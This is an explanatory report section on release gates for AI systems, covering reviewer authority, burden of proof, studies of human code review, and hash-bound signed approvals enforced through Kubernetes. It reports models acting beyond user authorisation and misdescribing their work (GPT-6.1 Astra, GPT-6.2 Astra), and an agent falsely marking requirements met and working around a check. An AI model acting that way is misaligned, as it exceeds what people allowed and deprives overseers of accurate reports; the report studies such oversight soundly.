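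### Recording conditions and dissent

A condition is useful only if somebody can tell when the team has broken it. "Monitor refunds closely" is too vague for that, but "Restore the old assistant if customers receive more than five disputed refunds in a day" is specific enough, provided the record names who counts the disputed refunds.

Sometimes the company will make an exception to one of its own rules. Srivastava requires a reason, an approver and an expiry date for each exception, and adds that an exception does not change the status of any claim. If the shop's owner accepts the risk of fraud for a week before Christmas, the claim about fraud remains unresolved, and the next reviewer should see it marked as unresolved.

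The record should also include each objection, who raised it and why, and the reply. This matters most when the person making the final decision wasn't at the review and would otherwise see only a recommendation.

### Advising and refusing

Some reviewers can only advise, while others have the authority to refuse a release, and the difference shows only when people disagree. The person in charge can go ahead with a release over an adviser's objection, but a refusal from a reviewer with that authority stops the release unless someone with more authority overrules it.

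OpenAI's main internal reviewers, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company, recommend which safeguards a deployment needs. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group can recommend approval, more evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, so the power to refuse a release lies with the leadership. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

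These arrangements may change soon. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August it was rewriting the document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. No rewritten version seems to be public as of early December. In its November account of its safety process, the company names the same group and board committee but says only that determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, which leaves open whether every release goes to the advisers.

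Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide together whether a model may go ahead. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies, adds that high-risk cases go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the company announced further changes in November, including a temporary halt to some tests that gave models internet access, but these changes concern testing rather than who decides.

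When a Google DeepMind model reaches an alert threshold for a dangerous capability, the company's plan for responding needs approval, which is a stronger word than recommendation. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes the policy, which lists bodies "such as" the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council or a Google-wide compliance council, but doesn't specify which of them must approve the plan. This description dates from 2025, and the company may have revised its policy since.

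A reviewer's formal authority is worth less if the reviewer works for the person who wants the release. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI put its safety department under a vice-president responsible for both research and safety. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development and launch decisions. Early involvement helps, because a fault is easier to fix before anyone has set a launch date. But the merged department looks closer to Srivastava's second level of independence, a separate team under the same management, than to the third.

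There is also a case for letting an executive make the final decision. Delays affect reviewers little, so a reviewer with an absolute veto may refuse too often, and an executive who has to decide can't shift responsibility to a committee. But an executive who has promised customers a launch date may be too willing to approve a release. A reasonable compromise is to give the reviewer power to refuse and let one named executive overrule her in writing. At the shop, that executive would be the owner.

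### Burden of proof

When the evidence about a release is inconclusive, as it often is, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The release is delayed if the team must show that it is acceptable, but goes ahead if the reviewer must show that it is unacceptable.

The launch of the space shuttle Challenger is the classic case of this burden being reversed. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning because the rubber seals in the boosters' joints stiffened in the cold. Thiokol recommended waiting for at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA managers challenged the data. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, in which a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four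 managers then reversed the recommendation over their engineers' objections. The shuttle took off at about 36°F (2°C), a seal failed, and all seven people on board died.

Thiokol's head of engineering later told the presidential commission investigating the accident that the company normally had to show it was ready to fly. That night, he said, it found itself trying to prove that the booster would not work and was unable to do so.

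NASA's managers had reason to doubt the evidence, since seals had also been damaged on a launch at 75°F (24°C) and the engineers couldn't say at what temperature one would fail. But the comparison made before the launch left out the flights without damage. When the commission included them, it found that seals had been damaged on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Under the normal burden of proof, doubts about the evidence would have postponed the launch, leaving time to make the full comparison.

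The commission also found that the officials who made the final decision didn't know that Thiokol had first advised against launching or that its engineers still objected.

At the shop, the product manager might ask the head of customer service to name one false refund that the new assistant has paid. She can't, because nobody has looked for one. If that is enough to get the release approved, the team benefits from having skipped the test. Requiring the team to show that customers can't easily get false refunds gives it a reason to run the test.

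When the team bears the burden of proof, a reviewer who dislikes a release could keep asking for more tests, because nobody can prove that a language model will never fail. Pass marks set in advance protect the team, because the reviewer can't raise them after seeing the results. Withdrawals are again the exception. An employee who reports false refunds shouldn't have to prove how they happened before the shop switches the refund tool off.

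### Safety cases as a condition

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to argue that the system is safe enough to use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the most advanced models, whose developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly required the company, for certain very capable models, to make an "affirmative case" that it had identified the main risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and reduced them to acceptable levels.

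OpenAI has begun to apply this burden to training, so a team can't continue just because nobody has found a fault. In August 2026 the company kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, while it gathered more evidence of alignment, Help Net Security reported. Mia Glaese, the vice-president now in charge of safety, said that staff could not proceed with training work until it met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

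OpenAI was more tentative about safety cases themselves. On 29 September it published practices for reinforcement learning, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company calling safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI said it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because AI models develop unexpected behaviour at each new level of capability. Safety cases therefore couldn't yet stop a training run, and the binding conditions were the narrower requirements on security and monitoring.

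By 18 November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. That is closer to a condition for continuing a run, but it is not a stated rule that a run must stop without an accepted safety case. Such a rule would also need someone to argue against the safety case, because the team that writes it wants to continue.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

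On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on two criteria, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports. The criteria were whether the model stayed within what users had authorised and how it reported its work back to them.

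Press accounts based on The Wall Street Journal's reporting give more detail. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and described its actions inaccurately. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* attributes the delay to concerns that OpenAI's own researchers had raised.

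Alongside the two failures, GPT-6.1 Astra showed less of what OpenAI calls laziness, as it was less likely than earlier models to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within scope. Separate pass marks for each criterion keep the problem visible, whereas in a single overall score the gain in persistence might have cancelled out the loss in obedience.

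In Srivastava's terms, the decision was closest to "remediate". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to find the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model.

The refusal is good evidence that OpenAI's review can stop a release, since giving up a planned launch is expensive. It is much weaker evidence of how the review works. Jain's statement, as the press reported it, included no scores or pass marks and didn't specify whether the Safety Advisory Group had recommended the refusal or who had made the final decision. Outsiders also can't rule out other motives, such as a wish to appear careful the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

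The missing scores matter more because of the model that followed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), in a passage that thezvi quotes, reports that the new model performed about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on the market. However, the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

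Honest reporting was one of the two criteria that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. GPT-6.2 Astra may have improved enough to meet the same standard, or OpenAI may have accepted a weakness in November that it had refused in September. Outsiders can't tell which without GPT-6.1 Astra's score and the pass mark.

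## How well human reviewers catch faults

The head of customer service spotted the missing fraud test because she asked whether anyone had tried to cheat the assistant. A busier reviewer might have seen 400 correct answers out of 400 and approved the assistant. A compulsory review ensures that somebody decides, but it makes releases safer only if that person catches faults that the team and its tests missed.

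Researchers have hardly measured how well human reviewers catch faults in AI releases. Most of the evidence comes from code review, in which a programmer checks a colleague's proposed change, called a pull request, before it merges into the main code. Code reviewers check smaller changes than release reviewers do, and check them far more often, so the figures from code review don't apply to release gates. But release reviews probably go wrong in the same ways.

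### What a reviewer adds

Suppose that 2% of the releases reaching review are bad and that a reviewer catches 70% of those. Out of 1,000 releases, 20 are bad. The reviewer stops 14 and lets 6 through, which is 0.6% of all releases. A second reviewer who is just as good and works independently would stop 70% of the remaining 6, leaving an average of 1.8, or 0.18%. If the second reviewer instead signs whatever the first one signed, the record shows two approvals but 6 bad releases still pass.

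Keeping two reviewers apart doesn't make them fully independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a theoretical article on AI in software security, draws on a 1985 result by Eckhardt and Lee that people who work separately tend to fail in the same places because some problems are hard for everyone. Suppose 10 of the 20 bad releases have easy faults, which any reviewer catches 95% of the time, and 10 have hard faults, which any reviewer catches 45% of the time. The average is still 70%, but two reviewers working separately now let through about three bad releases instead of 1.8, and nearly all of those have hard faults. A second reviewer with different knowledge, such as the shop's accountant, may therefore help more than a second person from customer service.

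The same reasoning applies to the team and its reviewer. In simplified form, Ghanem's formula is:

P(fault escapes) = P(fault) × P(miss) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the team makes most of its mistakes in the situations where the reviewer tends to overlook them. If neither the team nor the reviewer thinks about fraud, for example, multiplying the two averages underestimates the chance that a mistake gets through.

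Compulsory review can also prevent faults before the review begins. Ghanem argues that people build more carefully when they expect to answer for their choices. The studies below don't measure that effect, so they may understate the benefit of review.

### Too little time

A reviewer with 20 hours a week and 10 releases to review has two hours for each. If the number of releases doubles but her hours stay the same, she has one hour for each. Suppose her catch rate then falls from 70% to 50%, an illustrative guess. If 2% of releases are bad, she previously passed 6 of the 20 bad ones in every 1,000 releases, and she now passes 20 of the 40 in every 2,000, so more than three times as many bad releases reach customers.

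*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company where the queue grew in this way. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3. Total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

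The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Automated reviewers covered much of the rest, and their coverage rose from about 19% to about 84%.

None of this establishes that reviewers caught fewer faults. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Reviewers can also read a change carefully and approve it without comment. Among changes of similar size by the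 same author in the same month, the AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. The safest conclusion is that human review did not keep up with output at this company, which put no limit on spending for AI tools.

Data from other organisations suggest that the problem is wider, but that AI may not be the only cause. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations. The share of pull requests with a formal human review was typically 8.1 percentage points lower when AI had helped write them, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor. For developers who run fleets of AI agents, the rate fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% in early 2024, before AI coding agents arrived. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged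 pull requests that people made with AI in open-source projects had no review or comment from anyone else.

### Evidence that the reviewer cannot interpret

More time helps little if the reviewer can't tell what the evidence means. Research on this problem is more limited. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) collects programmers' accounts of their work. Some say that AI-written code has no human author who can explain it, so they have to work out its purpose before they can judge it. One found a few hours of this more draining than twice as long spent writing code. These accounts may help explain why reviewers miss faults, but they don't measure how many faults reviewers miss as a result.

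The closest experiment, reported in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), used AI models to review five short programs, each with one planted bug. A model found every textbook bug, such as a mishandled leap year, in every run. Detection ranged from 0% to 100% for bugs that could be recognised only with business knowledge the models had not been given. In all five runs on one program, the reviewing model questioned an assumption about sorting, overlooked the faulty calculation, and declared the code correct.

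That result doesn't measure how often people detect faults, but human reviewers also can't recognise a breach of a rule they don't know. Suppose the shop refunds delivery charges only when goods arrive broken, and in a test conversation the new assistant refunds the charge to a customer who has changed her mind. The head of customer service would see the fault, but a warehouse reviewer who doesn't know the rule might notice only that the assistant was polite and the customer was happy.

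Jarmak adds that a reviewer can look ineffective because the review screen didn't show the evidence. Before replacing a reviewer who missed a fault, the shop's owner should check whether the review package included the refund policy.

### Deference to a machine's recommendation

The shop could try to save time by having a language model read the package first and put a recommendation at the top. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The reviews shifted the developers' attention, and the developers found more minor faults but no additional serious ones. They also saved no time and felt no more confident. This is little benefit for a release review, where serious faults matter most.

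People have long deferred to machines. Parasuraman and Manzey, in research that Ghanem summarises, found that both experts and novices stop checking a system that is usually right, and that training does little to prevent this. Perry and colleagues found that programmers given an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. A reviewer with no stake in the code may be more sceptical than these programmers, who were writing it themselves.

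An automated reviewer's recommendation is least useful when the reviewer runs on a model related to the one under review. Ghanem cites evidence that models score their own output more favourably than human judges do. If the shop's assistant and its automated reviewer run on the same model, a person who follows the recommendation may miss the same faults the model misses.

One remedy is to hide the recommendation until the reviewer has written down her own view. Buçinca and colleagues found that designs of this kind reduced people's overreliance on a machine. Ghanem predicts, as an untested hypothesis, that they would also keep a reviewer's errors more independent of an AI builder's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue in reviewers of AI-written changes.

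### A long run of approvals

Reviewers may also grow less careful as they get used to approving. To test this, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of changes that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. It compared the earlier and later reviews of each of 400 reviewers over about seven months. Each reviewer had handled at least 10 such changes.

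The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. These rates are low partly because many reviews end in a comment with no verdict. When the researchers pooled all the reviews and sorted them by the reviewer's experience, the rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut back most on comments. In the later period, 52% of reviewers approved more often, 28% approved less often, and the rest didn't change.

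One explanation is that the agents improved, since their developers updated them during the study. Yu and colleagues can't rule this out because they had no direct measure of code quality. Two findings suggest that habit is the cause instead. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months. But a reviewer who has learned which parts of an agent's work are reliable could sensibly comment less.

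The study also found that the median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. That probably reflects longer queues rather than slower reading, so a company can't use turnaround time to judge how careful its reviews are.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, sending long streaks of approvals for a second look, and showing reviewers how their approval rates change over time, but they did not test any of these measures. Rotation could make reviews worse at a small company. If the company's only expert on refunds takes every third review, she may stay more alert, but people who know less about refunds will do the rest.

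### Approval boards and failure rates

The best-known evidence against compulsory approval comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a group that surveys people who build and run software. For DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, almost 1,000 people reported how often they released the main application they worked on, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they recovered from failures, and what share of changes caused problems that needed fixing. DORA used the answers to sort teams into four groups, from elite to low performers.

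Respondents to DORA's survey were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if significant changes needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager. DORA also found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. DORA's explanation is that waiting for approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in larger, riskier batches.

The finding about failures deserves more weight than the figure of 2.6. Two of the four performance measures track speed, so a board that delays releases lowers a team's score even if it prevents harm. The low performers were only 12% of the sample, or about 120 people. And a survey taken at one time can't show whether boards cause problems or are set up by companies that already have them. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals.

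A defender of release gates can reply that DORA studied ordinary software. Its measure of failure counts changes that degrade a service and then need a repair, such as one that stops a website from loading. An assistant that pays false refunds may not count as a failure until somebody checks the accounts. DORA prefers tests, monitoring and quick repair, which work well when faults appear early and are easy to reverse, but they can't replace review before a developer publishes a model's weights.

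The disagreement is also narrower than it looks, because DORA wants a colleague on the same team to approve every change and would let boards weigh in on major trade-offs between speed and business risk, which is close to what a release reviewer decides. DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on the 2019 result. It warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its effects, and that treating all changes alike takes attention away from the risky ones. Both warnings support a gate that reserves full review for a few release classes and gives it to someone who knows the product.

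For *Implementing technology change*, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority analysed more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. Advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year. Of all major changes, 3.8% caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of changes overall. The higher rate doesn't prove that the boards were useless, because major changes are harder and teams may have fixed some faults in anticipation of a review. Still, major changes caused 2,600 incidents that year, so the boards that rejected none probably missed some faults.

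The FCA also found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents. This is a correlation too, but it weakens any argument for abolishing oversight based on DORA's result. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases also did better, which is consistent with DORA's explanation.

A later survey of financial firms by Octopus Deploy, a company that sells deployment software, again linked committees to slower delivery. Fleming's *How regulated organizations accelerate through smart approvals* reports that firms using cross-department committees scored about 40–60% lower on delivery performance than firms with complicated approval chains but no committee. The score does not show whether the committees prevented any failures.

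### Conditions for effective review

Ghanem proposes seven conditions that a human review must meet to count as independent oversight, each with a sign that a company can measure. Two concern the reviewer's organisational independence and authority to halt the system. The other five relate directly to whether the reviewer catches faults.

| Condition | What it requires | Measurable sign |
|---|---|---|
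| Competence | The reviewer can do the task without the machine and regularly practises doing so. | The share of planted faults the reviewer catches unaided |
| Time | The deadline leaves longer than a competent reviewer needs. | Median review time against the time allowed, and the length of the queue |
| Information | The reviewer has the evidence, its origin and the machine's uncertainty when deciding. | Missing fields in an audit of decision records |
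| Judgement before the verdict | The reviewer records a view before seeing the machine's recommendation. | The share of decisions with such a record, and how often the two disagree |
| Vigilance | The reviewer meets planted faults and varying reliability, so that checking stays a habit. | The catch rate over time, and how often the reviewer overrules the machine compared with how often the machine is wrong |

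If the shop's automated reviewer is wrong in 5% of cases and the head of customer service has accepted all 200 of its recommendations, about ten of those were probably wrong. That is a reason to re-examine how she reviews them, even if no customer has complained.

These are proposals, and Ghanem's article reports no new experiment to test them. The support for individual conditions comes from other settings. A reviewer can also easily satisfy some of the signs without reviewing any better, for example by leaving the page open for an hour while doing something else, or by typing "looks fine" before opening the recommendation.

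Ghanem also predicts that when there are too many actions for people to check properly, checking a sample will catch more errors than asking people to approve every one, provided that each action is reversible and limited in its effects. This prediction is also untested. At the shop, it would mean auditing a sample of the corrections to opening hours and saving the reviewer's time for new models and new instructions.

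### Testing reviewers with planted faults

Counts of approvals and comments can't reveal what a reviewer missed. Planted faults can, because somebody knows the right answer in advance.

To test whether the head of customer service catches faults, the shop's owner could give her an evidence package with a planted fault, such as a refund limit changed from £50 to £500 or a summary that leaves out a failed test. She would know that some packages contain planted faults, but not which ones. The owner would have to keep the altered version away from the deployment program and tell her about the fault after she decides. A separate test would be needed to check that the program blocks a release when she refuses it.

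A small company will struggle to plant enough faults to measure a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If she catches 14 out of 20, her measured catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. At one planted fault a month, even that test would take 20 months. A practice session with old packages is quicker, but reviewers who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual.

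Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. Ghanem's "coincident-failure ratio" is the rate at which a reviewer misses her team's own faults divided by the rate at which she misses faults planted by someone else. If she misses 60% of the team's faults and 30% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2. In the earlier example, the share of releases that are bad but still pass would then be 1.2%, twice the 0.6% estimated from the planted faults.

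Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each type of fault, since a reviewer may be good at spotting wrong prices but poor at spotting fraud. The planted faults should stay secret and change regularly, or reviewers will learn to look for those and little else. The shop can count only the real faults it eventually learns of, so the true ratio could be higher still.

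## Tying an approval to the system that is released

The head of customer service has approved the new assistant to serve customers for 30 days, provided that an employee authorises every refund. So far her decision is recorded only in meeting notes, which the deployment program can't read. The program needs a reliable way to check that the files it is about to release are the ones she approved and that her approval still holds.

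### Fixing the artifact

The product team first stops editing and collects everything that affects the assistant's behavior: the model's identifier, the system prompt, the filter, the tool permissions and the settings. The refund condition adds a sixth item, the payment system's rule that rejects refunds without an employee's login. That rule is outside the assistant and easy to forget. If the team left it out, somebody could later switch off the login check and the artifact would appear unchanged.

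A program then computes a hash of each item, a short fingerprint that changes when the contents change. SHA-256, a common method, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. Anyone who has the file can repeat the calculation, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The program lists the six hashes in a file called a manifest and hashes that file too. This last hash identifies the whole artifact, so it changes if someone adds even a comma to the prompt.

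The team has to freeze the files before it computes the hashes. *Beyond Object Validation* (Liu, 2026) proposes rules for releases made of several linked files. In one of Liu's projects, a report had changed after the manifest recorded its hash. Under the rules, any change after the freeze sends the release back to the building stage and cancels approvals tied to the old hash. Liu drew the rules from three related in-house systems, and nobody has yet compared the full set with existing checks.

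A company that holds a model's weights can hash them directly, but the shop rents its model, so it can only record the developer's exact version identifier, preferably one that the developer promises never to reuse for different weights. If the developer breaks that promise, every hash at the shop will still match. Asking the model a fixed set of questions each night might reveal the change.

### What "version 5" leaves open

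Suppose the approval record contained only "version 5 approved". The reviewer turned down the version 5 that the team submitted, which could pay refunds unsupervised, and approved one that couldn't. The record would fit both, so the deployment program could release the one she turned down.

The contents can also change while the label stays the same. If the developer supplies new weights, or someone edits the prompt, loosens a filter or raises the refund limit, the assistant is still called "version 5" unless somebody remembers to change the number.

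*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an AI agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank in shadow mode. The agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule outside the model stripped the accent marks from Vietnamese names. An approval that identified only the model would have covered both the faulty configuration and the corrected one.

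A program that identifies a file only by name can also fetch the wrong one. Liu cites a test build of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, that fetched a malicious package called "torchtriton" from a public index instead of the project's own index. The malicious package had the expected name, but its hash would not have matched the intended package's.

Tuan and Sanyal propose a certificate whose signature covers the hash of the agent's code, the model version, and the version of the industry rules used to generate the tests. A change to any of the three cancels the certificate. This is stricter than approving "version 5", but two of the three items are version labels, so the certificate depends on those labels being accurate. Their pilot study compared ways of generating tests and did not test the certificate.

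### Attaching the evidence

Each test report should include the hash of the tested artifact. The team ran the shop's 400 questions on the unrestricted assistant. The restricted assistant has different tool permissions, and therefore a different hash, so the team runs the questions again on that version. It also adds the login rule test that the reviewer asked for.

The test program should write these reports, because a team can tick a box without running anything. In early versions of the software behind *IACDM*, the AI agent marked its own requirements as met. One required document was missing from almost all the recovered projects, although the agent had marked it as complete every time. The software now accepts "tests passed" only after a separate process has observed a passing run.

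That stricter check then blocked four projects whose tests had passed, because it couldn't read their output, and the agents worked around the check. These are uncontrolled observations by the method's own developer, but they suggest that the shop should test its gate on a good release as well as a bad one.

Evidence can contradict itself even when every hash is correct. In one of Liu's releases, the records supported a score of 60 and a failed certificate, but the report gave a score of 100. Every automated check passed because none compared the report with the records. Liu's remedy is to recompute important conclusions from the original records, using code that the report generator doesn't use. At the shop, a program would count the failures in the raw test log instead of relying on a summary that reads "all passed".

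### The approval record

Liu requires every approval to include the type of decision, the approver's role, the artifact's exact version and hash, and the time. The table adds fields for the shop's release classes, conditions and time limit.

| Field | Entry for the shop's update | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact version and hash | Version 5, restricted, with the manifest's 64-character hash | The approval fits several artifacts. |
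| Decision type | Permission to release | Somebody uses a budget approval as a release approval. |
| Release class | Production | An approval for 200 volunteers opens the assistant to everyone. |
| Decision | Approve | A program may treat any record, even a rejection, as consent. |
| Approver and role | Head of customer service, release reviewer | Anyone with an account can approve. |
| Evidence | Hash of the evidence package | Somebody can replace the test results afterwards. |
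| Conditions | An employee authorises every refund. | The restriction disappears after the meeting. |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:00 | Nobody can tell which of two decisions came last. |
| Expiry | 2 January 2027, 14:00 | A trial becomes permanent. |

The decision type matters because several people may approve different things about the same artifact. The accountant approves the new model's price, an engineer approves the payment test, and the head of customer service approves the release. If the deployment program accepts any approval with the right hash, the accountant's approval can trigger the release to customers, even though she reviewed only the price.

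Liu describes a document-exchange product in which confirming that formulas survived a conversion and permitting the file to be sent are separate approvals. Liu gives each approval a scope with two parts: what the decision covers, from one observation to a whole project, and how much it allows the company to publish, from one field to a public release. An approval authorises an action only if the action falls within both parts. Approval of one document therefore can't authorise the publication of a whole package unless an explicit policy allows it.

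An expiry date is useful because evidence becomes outdated. For example, customers may find ways to cheat the assistant that nobody thought of in December. But the deployment program runs only when somebody releases something, so nothing will happen on 2 January unless another program checks the date. That program has to return customers to the old assistant, whose approval must still be valid.

### Signing, and who may sign

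The review system now signs the record. A digital signature uses two linked keys, which are very large numbers. The system creates the signature with a private key, which stays secret, and anyone can verify it with the public key. If somebody changes the expiry date from January to June, verification fails. A hash alone would not reveal the change, because the person who altered the record could compute a new hash, but they could not create a new valid signature without the private key.

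A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this record. It doesn't show that the reviewer read the evidence, or rule out that someone stole her key. The deployment program needs only the public key to check the signature, so the shop can keep the private key where neither that program nor the product team can use it.

The signer should also be someone who did not request the release or help to build it. Saltzer and Schroeder made a similar argument in 1975 for locks that need two keys, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to open them. The shop's program can enforce the rule by comparing the approver with the requester and with everyone who changed the artifact since the last approval.

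The comparison fails if one employee has two accounts. It also fails if a product manager can edit the list of authorised reviewers and add a friend, so changes to that list also need a second person's approval.

### The decision

The product manager requests the release. The deployment program works out the release class, as described earlier, and makes this decision:

```text
may_release(artifact, class, requester):
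    required = requirements_for(class)
    if required is missing or empty:
        return REFUSE

    h = hash(artifact)
    for each r in required:
        a = newest record of type r.type for hash h and this class
        if not (a exists
                and a's signature is valid
                and a.decision == "approve"
                and a.role == r.role
                and a.time <= now < a.expiry
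                and nobody has revoked a
                and a.signer is neither the requester
                    nor an author of the artifact):
            return REFUSE

    return ALLOW
```

The shop's production class might require a passing test report signed by the test program and a release approval signed by the head of customer service. Each must be present, valid, current and bound to this artifact. The gate must also refuse the release if an error occurs at any point.

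The check for an empty list is easy to leave out. Without it, if somebody creates a new class and forgets to give it any requirements, the loop has nothing to test and the program reaches "ALLOW". The program also uses the newest record, so if the reviewer approves an artifact at 14:00, then learns something alarming and rejects the same artifact at 16:00, the rejection counts.

After an "ALLOW", the program has to release the same files that it hashed. If it downloads them again by name, somebody could have replaced them after they were hashed. It should also switch all the parts at once. Otherwise, some customers might briefly get the new model with the old prompt, a combination that nobody has approved. Liu's method prepares the complete package in a temporary folder, then renames the folder in a single step.

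Finally, the program logs the request, the hash, the records it relied on and the result, even when it refuses the request. The shop can use the log to check later whether the assistant that customers are using matches the last one the program allowed.

### Where the check can sit

The earliest place to check an approval is the build pipeline, the series of programs that assembles and tests a new version. A check there gives the team a quick result, but it misses files that an engineer copies to the server by hand.

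A model registry, which stores models and their versions, can block a model from being marked as ready for production. This works if every system fetches its models from the registry. But the registry may have no record of the prompt or the refund tool.

The cluster, the group of machines that runs the company's programs, can check each program before starting it. This admission check covers releases that arrive by any route, including recovery scripts.

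The last place for the check is the serving layer, the software that receives a customer's message and passes it to the model. It can hash the prompt actually in use and detect when an approval expires, but a fault in the check can interrupt a working service. A sensible arrangement is an early check for quick feedback and a compulsory one as close to customers as the company can manage.

Tuan and Sanyal propose putting the gate in the infrastructure beneath the application, so that the application's code can't bypass it. Their design enforces the gate in production but skips it in development and staging (a test copy of the live system), so its security depends partly on each environment being labeled correctly.

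### Kubernetes admission checks

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running clusters, has a built-in place for such a check. Each program comes in a container image, a package that also holds the files the program needs. Requests to run these images go to an API server. According to the documentation for version 1.36, admission checks run after the server identifies the requester and checks their permissions, but before it stores the change.

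The shop can add its own check as a validating webhook, a separate program that the API server calls over the network. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, written for version 1.35, explains the exchange. The server sends a description of the request, and the webhook returns "allowed" as true or false, with an optional reason. A separate setting determines what happens if the webhook doesn't answer. Validating webhooks run after any webhooks that modify the request, so they check its final form. The shop's webhook would look up the image's hash, apply the decision rule above, and refuse any image without a valid approval.

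Kubernetes sends the webhook only the requests that match its rules. The Kubernetes documentation warns that if those rules select programs by label, users may be able to skip the check by setting the labels themselves. The webhook must also reject any image that isn't identified by a hash, because somebody could later attach a tag to different contents. A sample request in the version 1.36 documentation identifies one image by the tag "v1" and another by a SHA-256 hash.

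Some parts of an AI system may never pass through the check. ImagePolicyWebhook, a specialised check for images, doesn't cover images that a program attaches as storage, which is one way to deliver model weights. If the shop's assistant reads its prompt from a database while running, editing the prompt doesn't involve a request to the API server. An approval that expires also doesn't stop a program that is already running.

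People with enough privileges can also remove the check. Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* explains that webhooks don't apply to changes to the webhook configuration, because that would create a circular dependency. They also don't apply during startup, before the server has loaded them.

The remedy is to load the rules from files on the server's disk, where they take effect as soon as the server is ready and nobody can change them through the API. Kubernetes (2026) moved this feature from alpha to beta in version 1.37, released on 26 August. Anyone who controls the disk can still change the files, and a cluster with several API servers needs a consistent copy on each.

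### Binary Authorization

Google's Binary Authorization checks signatures when somebody deploys a container image. According to Google Cloud, each signature, called an attestation, shows that an earlier process finished, such as a build by a particular system. The company deploying the image writes a policy with the criteria an image must meet and sets up attestors to verify the signatures. If all the attestations for an image are verified, Google Cloud allows it to be deployed.

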